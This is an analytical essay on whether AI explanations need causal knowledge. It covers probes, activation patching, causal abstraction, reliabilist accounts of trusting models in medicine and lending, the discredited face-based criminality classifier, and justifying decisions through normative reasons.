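X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are the activations, which are the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next. Setting one number in H₂ to zero is an intervention.

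Very few sciences have an object of study as convenient as a model. A researcher with access to the model can read and set every variable, and the same input with the same intervention always gives the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist knowing the precise reactions in every cell of the body, and point out that the biologist might still not understand the organism.

One way to look for understanding is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal activity. A very small network shows what a probe can miss. Its input x is 0 or 1. Two hidden units both copy the input, so a = x and b = x, and the output is

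y = 1·a + 0·b.

A probe trained on b recovers x every time. Unit b is also perfectly correlated with the output, since y is 1 exactly when b is 1. We can run the network on x = 1 and overwrite one unit at a time.

| Intervention | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(a = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Changing a from 1 to 0 changes the output by 1, but changing b has no effect. A probe trained on a would also have been perfect, so we could not have used probe accuracy to determine which unit the network uses. Conditional SHAP scores have the same weakness when they are nonzero for an input that the model ignores.

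Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether activity inside a network represents something. The activity must carry the information, the model must use it, and it must be possible to make the activity misrepresent. This last condition means that if a researcher copies in activity from an input with a different property, the model should process the current input as if it had that property. Unit a meets all three conditions, but unit b meets only the first.

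Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence for interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's scheme, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. They apply it to a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the information is available in that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing the refusals. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The counterfactual level concerns what change inside the model would have made it refuse a particular jailbreak that worked.

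Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single run of a network with fixed weights, because the researcher can rerun the same prompt with the activation changed, as in the table, and see what the output would have been. It is harder to test claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". The researcher must already know which numbers represent recognising harm and what to change them to.

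### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers replace part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run and measure the change in output. They often demonstrate it on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In a corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, so the right continuation is "John". The score is how much more likely the model makes "Mary" than "John".

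1. Run the model on the clean sentence, record the score and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the activations of one part of the model with those saved from the clean run. Let everything after that part compute as usual, and record the score.
4. Work out how much of the lost preference for "Mary" the patch has restored.

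Asiaee gives the usual formula for the last step:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the scores are 4 for the clean run, −2 for the corrupted run and 2.5 for the patched run. The recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it.

Researchers then average recovery over many sentences, which can hide differences between them. A mean of 0.75 could come from a part that recovers 0.75 in every sentence, or from one that recovers 1 in three sentences out of four and 0 in the rest. Asiaee's version also counts any negative recovery as 0, so a patch that makes the result worse gets the same score as one that has no effect.

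Sampling error is a further problem. Asiaee complains that researchers typically report a single number, often after checking the results as they come in. If the recovery always lies between 0 and 1, then the number of runs n that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence, an error of 0.05 takes 738 runs and an error of 0.01 takes about 18,400. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance, so Asiaee also derives intervals that stay valid whenever the researcher decides to stop. When Asiaee applied these methods to GPT-2 Small and to networks that read handwritten digits, some strong claims held up, but some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

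Even a precise result is easy to overstate. In the "Mary" example, patching shows that restoring one part is enough to bring the behaviour back, but not that the model needs that part. For example, a network might have two units, c = x and d = x, and output the larger of the two. If the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, copying c = 1 from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the output completely. But setting c to 0 in the clean run leaves the output at 1, because d is still 1. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend patching in both directions. There is a separate dispute over whether a network with such backup parts has one causal explanation or several.

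### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that part of a network matters without showing what it computes. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about what the parts compute. The researcher proposes a simple causal model of what the network might be doing, states which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the model, and checks whether the model and the network respond the same way to matching interventions.

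Suppose a network adds three numbers, p, q and r. A researcher thinks that it first adds p and q, stores the sum in a hidden unit h, and then adds r. The simple model is

S = p + q, Y = S + r,

with S corresponding to h. The researcher picks two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 1), for which the correct totals are 6 and 10. In the simple model, S is 3 for the first input and 9 for the second. If we swap the 9 into the first calculation, the simple model gives 9 + 3 = 12.

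The researcher now makes the matching swap in the network by copying h from the run on (4, 5, 1) into the run on (1, 2, 3). If h holds the sum p + q, the network will also output 12. If h holds only p, and the network adds q and r later, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the hypothesis is wrong. Ordinary testing could not have distinguished these two versions of the network, because both give the correct total for every ordinary input.

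Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report how often the outputs match, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. Asiaee points out that this accuracy depends on which swaps the researchers try. In a simple model with many variables, swapping each variable with probability 0.5 is a much more severe test than swapping each with probability 0.1, so a score of 95% means little unless the researcher says which test produced it.

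### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. In the case of the two adding networks, the explanation "It adds p and q first" is behaviourally faithful to both but explanatorily faithful to only one.

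They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network itself, and not a larger product that might also include search tools or several models. An account based on a model's written reasoning falls outside the definition for this reason.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
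- *Causal-mechanistic*: it gives a continuous chain from cause to effect without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" cites a general law. An account of how heated atoms vibrate harder and move further apart gives the mechanism.
- *Falsifiable*: evidence could show it to be wrong, as the output of 9 did for the adding network.

The definition excludes correlational justification. Their example is a rule that predicts above-average ice cream sales from reports of shark attacks, when hot weather plausibly causes both. The definition also excludes explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". They attach no value judgement to the word "mechanistic" and think it highly plausible that other kinds of interpretability are useful in practice.

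The ontic condition is the hardest to check, since nobody can look inside a network and see whether a proposed part is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if a false theory kept making successful new predictions. By this reasoning, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer and holds up under interventions is probably close to the truth. The argument is reasonable, but it narrows the gap between their view and the one they oppose, because it makes trust in a mechanism depend on successful predictions too. Their standard is still more demanding than accurate prediction of outputs, since it covers the intermediate steps and the effects of interventions.

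They also acknowledge that the project depends on an unproved conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. A network might rely on concepts that nobody can translate into human terms.

The best evidence on this question comes from tracing mechanisms in working language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated its computation with 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". They found that Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the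 model answered "Sacramento".

This is a causal explanation in the full interventionist sense, with a prediction that could have failed. It is incomplete, because the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin alongside the path through Texas. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of the model's everyday outputs that anyone could explain this way.

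*WASD* (2026) aims to make such explanations shorter by searching for the smallest set of conditions on individual neurons that is enough to keep a model's output the same when the input varies. In tests on film reviews and factual statements, its explanations were more compact and more faithful than attribution graphs, the kind of diagram that the Haiku study used. Extending the method to larger models and more complex behaviours remains future work.

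### Do causal findings hold in new conditions?

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. To see how common this is, they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the strength of each claim's wording with the evidence its method could provide. A paper might use a probe but say that the model "encodes" a concept, or report an average effect of patching and call the patched part "the circuit" for a behaviour.

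Roughly half of the audited claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. But the audit was a pilot study that assigned a fixed causal meaning to common verbs, and an author who writes "encodes" may mean only that a probe can read the information. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and attribute the gap to the field's immature terminology rather than to unreliable findings. The audit shows that readers can easily be misled, but it doesn't show that half of the findings are false.

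They also list methods that worked at first and then failed. Probes lose accuracy on new kinds of data. Edits to a fact stored in a language model can stop working when someone rephrases the question. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour such as politeness, but it can become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

The failure of probes fits the case for causes well, but edits and steering are interventions, and their real effects in the original experiments did not carry over. A successful intervention therefore can't guarantee the same result in new conditions. Joshi and colleagues recognise this and ask researchers to state which quantity they are measuring, which interventions they have in mind, and which other explanations would fit the same results. They illustrate the last point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the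 filings or weighing them won't tell them apart, but a magnet will. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's examples, analysing those examples can't show which of the two a pattern of activity represents.

Some researchers, including a team at Google DeepMind that has changed its aims, prefer to judge interpretability by its success on practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations consistent with passing the test but failing in real use. This is a good reason to vary the test conditions, but less clearly a reason to trace mechanisms, because a practitioner can learn a lot about where a method fails by trying it in many settings.

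### Karimi's theorems

The most ambitious claim for causes comes from Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*. Karimi thinks that researchers disagree about explanations because they have ignored the standard that would settle their disputes, the true causal model of the system. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
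2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model transform inputs into outputs?
4. How do the model's internal mechanisms function?
5. Why did the model make this decision?
6. Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

One theorem is that the true causal model M is sufficient to answer all six questions. The other is that M is necessary, meaning that any rival model M̂ that differs from M in an equation, or in the probabilities of its outside influences, would answer at least one of them incorrectly.

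The necessity theorem depends on a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that coincides exactly with what M predicts, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Write Q(M) for the answer that M gives to question Q. The proof then takes three steps:

- M̂ differs from M, so by the assumption there is a question Q for which Q(M̂) ≠ Q(M).
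- By the definition, the correct answer to Q is Q(M).
- So M̂ gives an incorrect answer to Q.

These three steps don't depend on what causes are or on what people want from an explanation. If we defined a correct answer as the one that the true probabilities give, and assumed that any two sets of probabilities disagree on some question, the same steps would prove that explanation requires complete statistical knowledge.

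Karimi's assumption is also stronger than it seems, because it has to exclude pairs of models that have different equations but give the same probabilities for everything that happens to borrowers, with or without interventions. For example, a borrower might default in one model if a hidden fair coin lands heads, and in the other if it lands tails.

Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and replies that the theorems define an ideal. Karimi compares it to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for a given set of probabilities, which researchers can only approximate. An ideal can be useful, but this one is a poor model for a claim of necessity, because a classifier can be optimal without knowing the true probabilities. Suppose the bank only wants to know whether each borrower is more likely to default or to repay. If our applicant's true risk of default is 34% and a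 model estimates 30%, the model still correctly classifies the applicant as more likely to repay.

The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, since a wrong causal model may fail on only one question. Suppose one analyst thinks missed payments lead to default through late fees, and another thinks a shortage of money causes both the missed payments and the default. At least one of them has the wrong model of borrowers, but both can correctly explain the refusal by rerunning the scoring model without the missed-payment flag.

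They can do this because the refusal and a default have separate causes. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that the inputs always cause the prediction but rarely count as causes of the true attribute. *FADO* (2026) likewise calls a feature "predictive" if it has a high SHAP score and "causal" if intervening on it would change the real outcome.

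Karimi's proof sometimes confuses causes in the world with causes of a model's output. Karimi argues that nobody can say how a model transforms inputs into outputs without the true causal model, and lists hidden common causes and reverse causation as obstacles. Those are serious problems for learning about borrowers from past records, but they don't stop a bank from rerunning its own program, where the score cannot change the entries in the file.

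The claim that a causal model is sufficient has a different weakness. The theorem shows only that someone with the true model could calculate the answers in principle. A bank that owns a neural network already has an exact causal model of it, namely the code and the weights. If that were enough in practice, nobody would need interpretability research. Karimi accepts that people can't follow billions of low-level variables and calls for causal abstractions that group them into understandable ones.

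The argument does support the conclusion that people who ask causal questions need causal knowledge. Two causal models can imply exactly the same correlations but different effects of an intervention, so observational data alone may not settle a causal question. This established result explains why the bank's records can't be used to separate the effect of late fees from that of a shortage of money. But the theorems assume the disputed claim that every request for an explanation is a causal question.

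Karimi's advice to practitioners is less demanding than the theorems. Karimi says that correlation-based explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge people need depends on their objective. Binkyte and colleagues also accept that purely statistical methods may be enough when there is a single goal and only limited changes need to be accounted for. A model validator who accepts these positions could still approve a scoring model without identifying any causes, provided that next year's applicants resemble last year's.

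## The view that a tested record is enough

A model validator who approves a scoring model because it performed well on past applicants relies on correlational justification. Some philosophers argue that this can be enough. On their view, a person may believe an output because the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody can say what caused that output.

The idea comes from process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Most people can't explain how they recognise a friend's face, but they are still justified in believing that the friend is in the room, because they usually recognise faces correctly. Someone who correctly guesses that the friend is next door has a true belief but not a justified one.

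In Goldman's theory, the believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable, as long as it is. A bank or hospital can't use the theory in that form, because it has to choose which models to rely on and needs evidence for the choice.

### Durán's two definitions

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, a version of the theory for computer simulations that asks for such evidence. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends it to machine learning and contrasts two definitions of justified belief:

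- *By transparency*: a person is justified in believing an output just in case someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path.
- *By reliability*: a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time.

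The definition by transparency is too weak as it stands. An analyst who traces our applicant's refusal to the mistyped weight knows the path, but has no reason to think that the applicant will default. A defender of transparency would have to add that the path must be good, and would then need a way to tell good paths from bad ones.

The definition by reliability needs care too. A model that has scored ten applicants and been right about all ten has a perfect record, but ten cases say little about the next thousand. Durán therefore treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and not merely as a past success rate. Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán proposes three kinds of indicator for it:

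- *Technical performance* covers testing, error handling, data collection and the like. For example, developers can compare a model's forecast of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a negative example. Its makers tested its software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to stop the overdoses that followed.
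- *Computer-based scientific practice* covers the expert knowledge, theories and causal structures that developers build into a system. BenevolentAI, a system for finding drugs, links diseases, genes and approved drugs in a graph based on published research. A team used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19.
- *Social construction of reliability* covers the debate through which a scientific community accepts or rejects a system's outputs. After the team proposed baricitinib, other researchers warned that it could weaken patients' defences against viruses. The team largely accepted the concern, and the debate helped to settle when people should rely on the system's suggestion.

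Durán holds that none of these is sufficient by itself, but does not say how to weigh them when they conflict. A validator could not use this list to decide whether to approve a model that passes every technical test but has no theory behind it.

The indicators can also hold in one place and fail in another. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgement of local clinicians. Success in American hospitals was therefore not enough to show that the system was reliable elsewhere, though disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that it was wrong.

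### The argument from medicine

People who think a tested record is enough often point to medicine, where evidence that a drug works can come long before an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the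 supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

On this view, testing matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is incomplete. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic models because nobody can explain it, some patients who could have been treated will go undiagnosed.

The comparison shows that people can have good reason to rely on something without knowing its mechanism, but not that they can do without causal evidence. A randomised trial is an intervention in which researchers assign the drug by chance, so a difference in outcomes between the groups is evidence that the drug caused it. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain, which is a causal claim, without knowing how it did so.

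Most accuracy figures for models come from old cases with known outcomes. Developers run the model on these cases and count how often its outputs match the outcomes. This measures an association, and can leave open whether using the model would help anyone. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200,000 people to two equal groups, and doctors screen one group for cancer with a model's help and the other without it. They find 600 cancers with the model and 400 without. Laboratory tests confirm all 600, so the model appears accurate, but 100 people in each group die of cancer. The trial then gives no sign that finding the additional 200 cancers saved lives, and many of those patients may have had surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them.

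Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. They also describe how a model with a good record can become unreliable. A model learns that people in a postcode with a toxic factory tend to have serious cancers, and it uses this pattern to resolve doubtful scans. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the model still overdiagnoses people who live there.

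Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many models change as they receive new data. A hospital that retrains its model every month would, in effect, be prescribing a slightly different drug each time. But drugs can also lose their effect, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant, so both drugs and models need repeated testing.

### The exchange in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*

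Véliz and colleagues were responding to *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, in which Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply computational reliabilism to medicine. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because a reliable system produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation.

They also argue that transparency can't provide this trust. If a second program describes how the dosing system works, the doctor has to trust that program, which may be just as opaque, and a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem. This is a fair worry about an elaborate explanation tool, but it is a much weaker objection to rerunning the model with one input changed, because the doctor can see the new output. Relying on test results also risks a regress, since a hospital that trusts a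 model because of those results must trust the people who labelled the test cases.

Durán and Jongsma claim only that a tested record can justify believing a model's output, not that it settles what to do. A model might reliably detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection, and two careful doctors could still disagree about whether to give antibiotics at once or wait for symptoms. Véliz and colleagues reply that belief and action are hard to separate when the output is a recommendation. If an opaque model recommends a course of chemotherapy, neither doctor nor patient can tell whether the recommendation favours a longer life over less pain.

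Véliz and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that Durán and Jongsma contradict themselves by saying that their theory "does not require transparency" and later calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. The second concerns automation complacency, people's tendency to overestimate how reliable software is, which may lead doctors to trust a system more than it deserves. Véliz and colleagues treat whether transparency would offer some protection as an open empirical question.

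In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) maintain that their theory is an alternative to transparency and does not require examining the algorithm's internal workings. They say that the list of indicators was never meant to be complete, and they accept a commentator's suggestion to add estimates of the uncertainty of each output. They also ask more of doctors, who should understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable.

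An open list of indicators can include randomised trials, which meets the objection that the original indicators would miss overtreatment. But the theory then gives less guidance in advance, because its defenders can respond to any failure by adding the indicator that would have caught it. A doctor who judges whether an output is reasonable also draws on medical knowledge, much of which is causal.

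Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that people can test a model's accuracy and fairness without knowing how it works. But they think transparency has a distinct value because it lets doctors question a model and learn from it. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into this, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. If she had deferred to an opaque model, this patient would have done just as well, but she would have learned nothing to use with later patients.

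A record is also weaker evidence when the model and its user disagree. Suppose a model and a doctor each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 patients. The model misdiagnoses 50 and the doctor 100, including 20 patients they both misdiagnose. They therefore disagree about 110 patients, with only the model wrong in 30 cases and only the doctor wrong in 80. The model is right in 73% of these disagreements, compared with 95% of all cases. A doctor with no other information should still side with the model, but one who can see why it disagrees may be able to identify some of the 30 cases where it is wrong.

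### The classifier that was said to detect criminals

Durán's main example of a good record that does not justify belief is a face classifier. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend their work on 1,856 ID photos of Chinese men, of whom 730 were convicted criminals or wanted suspects. Their best classifier labelled 89.51% of the photos correctly, compared with the 61% that would have been correct if every man had been labelled a non-criminal.

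They also reported an AUC of 0.954. This means that, given one photo from each group, the classifier would score the criminal's as more likely to be criminal 95.4% of the time. (Durán takes the figure to mean that about 95% of the labels were correct, a misreading that does not affect the argument.)

Some of the trouble is visible without any knowledge of causes. Critics had warned of the danger of such accurate software, and Wu and Zhang replied by working out what a positive result would mean for an ordinary man. They assumed that the classifier flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of people are criminals:

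P(criminal | flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044.

So more than 95 out of every 100 men it flagged would be innocent. Yet about 93% of all its outputs would be true, because it would correctly clear most of the innocent. Whether it meets Durán's definition, that outputs are true "most of the time", depends on whether we count all the outputs or only the accusations. Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of their method, partly for this reason.

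By this calculation, a flagged man is still about 12 times as likely as average to be a criminal, which would be remarkable if true. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out a fluke by shuffling the labels at random and retraining. Accuracy fell to 48%, so the classifier was not just memorising photos. But shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the way the photos were made, as well as any link between the labels and the faces, so the test can't show which link the classifier had learned.

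The photos of criminals were government-issued ID portraits from police sources. The others came from the internet, and organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of them for their websites. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that any consistent difference between the two sources would match the labels perfectly. Wu and Zhang had added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and accuracy fell to 76.88%, but such noise would not hide a more relaxed expression. Wu and Zhang also conceded that they could not control for the men's social and economic status, and expected accuracy to drop if they could.

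Bowyer and colleagues then showed how easily such a result can arise. They trained a simple classifier of their own to tell police mugshots from a standard collection of other face photos, labelling the mugshots "criminal". It was right about 95.86% of the photos they had held back. They then gave it 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. This doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's classifier made the same mistake, but it shows that accuracy on their own photos can't rule it out. (Models that read medical images have learned similar shortcuts.)

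### Can the indicators exclude it?

Durán accepts that Wu and Zhang's classifier passes some technical tests, but rejects it mainly because it lacks a scientific basis. The classifier makes no use of criminal psychology, social research on crime or the law, and Durán dismisses such work as "just a bunch of data analysis". But theories of crime are largely about its causes, and Durán's list of what developers should build into a system includes "causal structures". Under this version of the theory, the user doesn't need to know what caused an output, but the system still relies on someone's causal knowledge of the domain.

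The technical indicators could expose the problem without a theory of crime. Durán's indicators include testing on data from outside the training distribution, and a third collection of photos would provide such data. Bowyer and colleagues also propose a simple rule that journals should reject any study in which the data for each label come from a different source. Someone still has to think of the right test, and Bowyer and colleagues thought of theirs by asking how the photos had been made. Knowing how the photos were made is also causal knowledge, but it concerns cameras and websites and is much easier to get than an account of why people commit crimes.

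Suppose the classifier had passed every such test, including one that Bowyer and colleagues suggest, on pairs of identical twins with only one convicted. If its outputs really were true most of the time, Durán's definition would count a belief in them as justified despite the missing theory. Durán partly allows for this, accepting that data analysis without a theory can support a belief if the relevant scientists later assess the outputs, for example by running clinical trials of a drug that a program has suggested. On this reading, background theory is a way of judging whether a program will remain reliable, and enough good testing can replace it.

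Bowyer and colleagues doubt, for a causal reason, that any classifier could achieve such a record at identifying criminals from their faces. They imagine photos of one man before he thinks of a crime, after he decides on it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Planning a crime, committing it or being convicted doesn't change a face in a distinctive way, so there is no sensible point at which the label should change. This is a strong reason to distrust a high score even before further testing.

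### Who relies on the model, and what is at stake

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but think it locates reliability in the wrong place. A belief results from a person reading an output, so the process to assess includes the person. In their example, a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

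Suppose the robot makes 1,000 such labels, 200 of them in smoke. It gets 100 wrong, including 80 of those made in smoke. A novice who trusts all the labels is right 90% of the time. An experienced operator who ignores the labels made in smoke trusts the other 800, of which 780 are correct, and so is right 97.5% of the time. The operator forms beliefs more reliably than the novice, even though both use the same software.

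Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. They use a familiar example from philosophy. You see a long queue at your bank on a Friday and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that the bank is open then. Most people would say you know it will be open if being wrong would mean a small fine, but if being wrong would be disastrous, they may say you don't know until you have checked.

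Other philosophers reply that the stakes affect what you should do, not what you know. A practitioner can leave that dispute open, since both sides would want more evidence before a dangerous decision. Suppose that acting on a true output gains 1 unit and acting on a false one costs c. If p is the probability that the output is true, then acting is better on average than doing nothing when

p > c / (1 + c).

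If c = 1, the output only has to be more likely true than false, but if c = 99, the probability that it is true must be above 99%.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that egregious errors count against a system's reliability however rarely they occur. A dosing system that is right 999 times in 1,000 and gives a tenfold overdose the other time has an excellent success rate, but few doctors would call it reliable. Requiring a higher success rate deals with part of this problem, but it still counts all errors alike, so a validator would also need to know how bad the errors can be.

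Most users can't assess any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, using methods such as trials where appropriate. Certifiers would also need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which describes the system's main parts, how they work together, the problems its developers foresee and what the developers have done about them. Without some information about the system's inner workings, a certifier can't tell where errors are likely to come from.

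They illustrate this with a rescue robot that maps radiation for police searching a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this may misread it in a contaminated room. The officer could not learn of this limit from a long record of accurate maps if every earlier search had involved solid sources, but a certifier who knew how the robot makes its map could warn them.

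## The view that a decision needs good reasons, whatever caused it

Testing can show that a model usually predicts correctly who will repay a loan or survive an operation, but it doesn't settle who should get the loan or the operation. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that the people affected by such decisions need good reasons for them, and that we can give those reasons without knowing what caused the decisions.

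The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anyone. In the example, John suspects he has caught a disease carried in blood. A donation van is visiting his university, and he knows the service tests donated blood and tells donors if they are infected. He gives blood because he can't be bothered to see his doctor. This explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since a doctor's test would have told him just as much without putting a patient at risk.

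There can also be good reasons for a decision that someone made from a poor motive. A healthy donor may give blood only to impress a colleague, but there are still good reasons to give blood.

### From good reasons to trust

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a decision should give the motivating reasons for it.
2. Post hoc tools such as LIME and SHAP promise motivating reasons but can't supply them, because they only fit a simpler model to the output afterwards.
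3. Normative reasons don't depend on what moved the decision-maker, so people can give them even for the decisions of a model that nobody understands.
4. Normative reasons are what matters to the people affected.
5. People can therefore trust a reliable model if there are good normative reasons for its decisions, even if nobody can explain them.

To support the fourth step, Babic and colleagues discuss a model that predicts whether a patient will die within the next 3 to 12 months. A description of how the model made its prediction would not help a doctor decide whether to tell the patient. They also imagine a child who throws a rock at a window. A parent who asks for an explanation wants to know why the child thought it was acceptable, not which arm the child used.

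The second step is too strong, since rerunning a model with one input changed reveals some of the causes of its output. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on this step, because even a perfect causal explanation of a refusal wouldn't show whether the refusal was right. The third step matters more, because it implies that we can judge whether a decision is justified without knowing anything about its causes.

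### The comparison with appeal courts

Babic and colleagues compare this with how American federal appeal courts work. An appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but she reviews the reasons in the written opinion, not the psychology behind them. In another example, a judge must rule on whether wetlands count as "navigable waters" under the US Clean Water Act. Evidence about how wetlands connect to rivers can support an answer whether or not the judge wants to protect wetlands.

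In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) makes a similar case about credit scoring, and points out that nobody expects a judge to provide a record of firing neurons. Górski wants lenders to set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the decision. A bank shouldn't simply point to a score, just as a court that relies on an expert witness can't simply report that the expert decided.

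Babic and colleagues mention in a footnote that the comparison has an exception, since evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant. If the bribe matters even when the judge's written reasons are flawless, it must be because it helped cause the decision.

Court rulings and algorithmic decisions also differ in who gives the reasons. A trial judge writes the opinion that the appeal court tests. A kidney-allocation program may give no reasons, so someone at the hospital has to write them afterwards to support a result they didn't choose. A capable writer can find respectable reasons for most results. Babic and colleagues recognise the danger that justifications will merely placate people, and they think humans should write them, because facts alone can't determine which values to put first. Górski is more open to automation and suggests that language models could draft justifications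 using logical rules written by experts. This could make the problem worse, because language models are very good at producing convincing reasons for a given conclusion.

### Tom's place in the kidney queue

The main example in *Justifiability and AI* is a patient called Tom, whom an automated system has placed low in a queue for kidneys. To justify his place, the hospital would compare him with the other patients on how badly each needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how well they would cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health they could expect to gain. It might also follow rules that hold regardless of the consequences, such as never considering race, ethnicity or religion.

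Suppose the hospital writes to Tom that the patients ahead of him will probably die within a year without a transplant, while his own condition is stable. It adds that its policy is to treat the most urgent cases first and that his race played no part. Doctors can check the claims about urgency against medical records, and Tom can dispute the policy. But the claim about race concerns what the program responds to, so nobody can establish it by thinking about which reasons would be good ones.

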